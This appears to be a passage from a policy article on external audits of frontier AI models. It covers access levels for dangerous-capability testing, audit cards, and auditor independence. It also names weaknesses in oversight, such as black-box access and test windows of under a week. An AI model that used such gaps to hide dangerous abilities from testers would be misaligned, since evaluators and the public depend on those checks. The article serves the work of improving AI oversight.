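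METR also reviewed an Anthropic risk report's discussion of automated research in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review doesn't cover Mythos Preview, but the doubt about surveys applies equally to the answers from 18 staff that Anthropic used to support its conclusion about that model.

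An audit with too little access can make a developer's claim look better supported than it is. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that testers may miss a dangerous ability if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. The paper describes three levels of access. At AL1, testers have only this question-and-answer access and minimal information about the model. At AL2, they also see some of its internal workings and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. At AL3, they can examine the model fully and retrain it. Finding nothing at AL1 is much weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing at AL3.

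Readers therefore need to know what access the testers had. Staufer and colleagues propose that each evaluation come with an audit card, a short record of who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Of the 20 reports they graded, 13 contained nothing about access, 17 contained nothing about how the testers were chosen or paid, and none gave a full account of either.

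### Cost, secrecy and independence

Audits take up developers' time because staff have to prepare the systems, answer questions and supervise outsiders. A thorough test can also delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with testers and use standard rules instead of negotiating new terms each time. That would save time, but a developer with close competitors may still object to waiting a month.

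Brundage and colleagues also note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, withdraw the finding when those conditions change, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. A bank could then check whether an audit still applied to the version of the model it was using.

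Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Someone with access to a model's internal probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An auditor who works for several developers could also unintentionally pass on what one of them has learned to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures already used in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them. METR's access to the unredacted report shows that at least some sharing is practical now. The public would still have to trust the auditor's account of the evidence that stayed secret.

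Auditor independence is probably the hardest problem. A private auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions, and a developer can look for a more lenient auditor. Even if it pays no fee, a developer that provides private information can strongly influence when outsiders test, what they test and what they publish.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that companies be prevented from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that staff wait before moving between developers and auditors. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They have not settled how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they examine. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as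 METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical problems well but could also benefit from more demand for audits.

Government testers may need developers' cooperation even though they don't need their fees. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.
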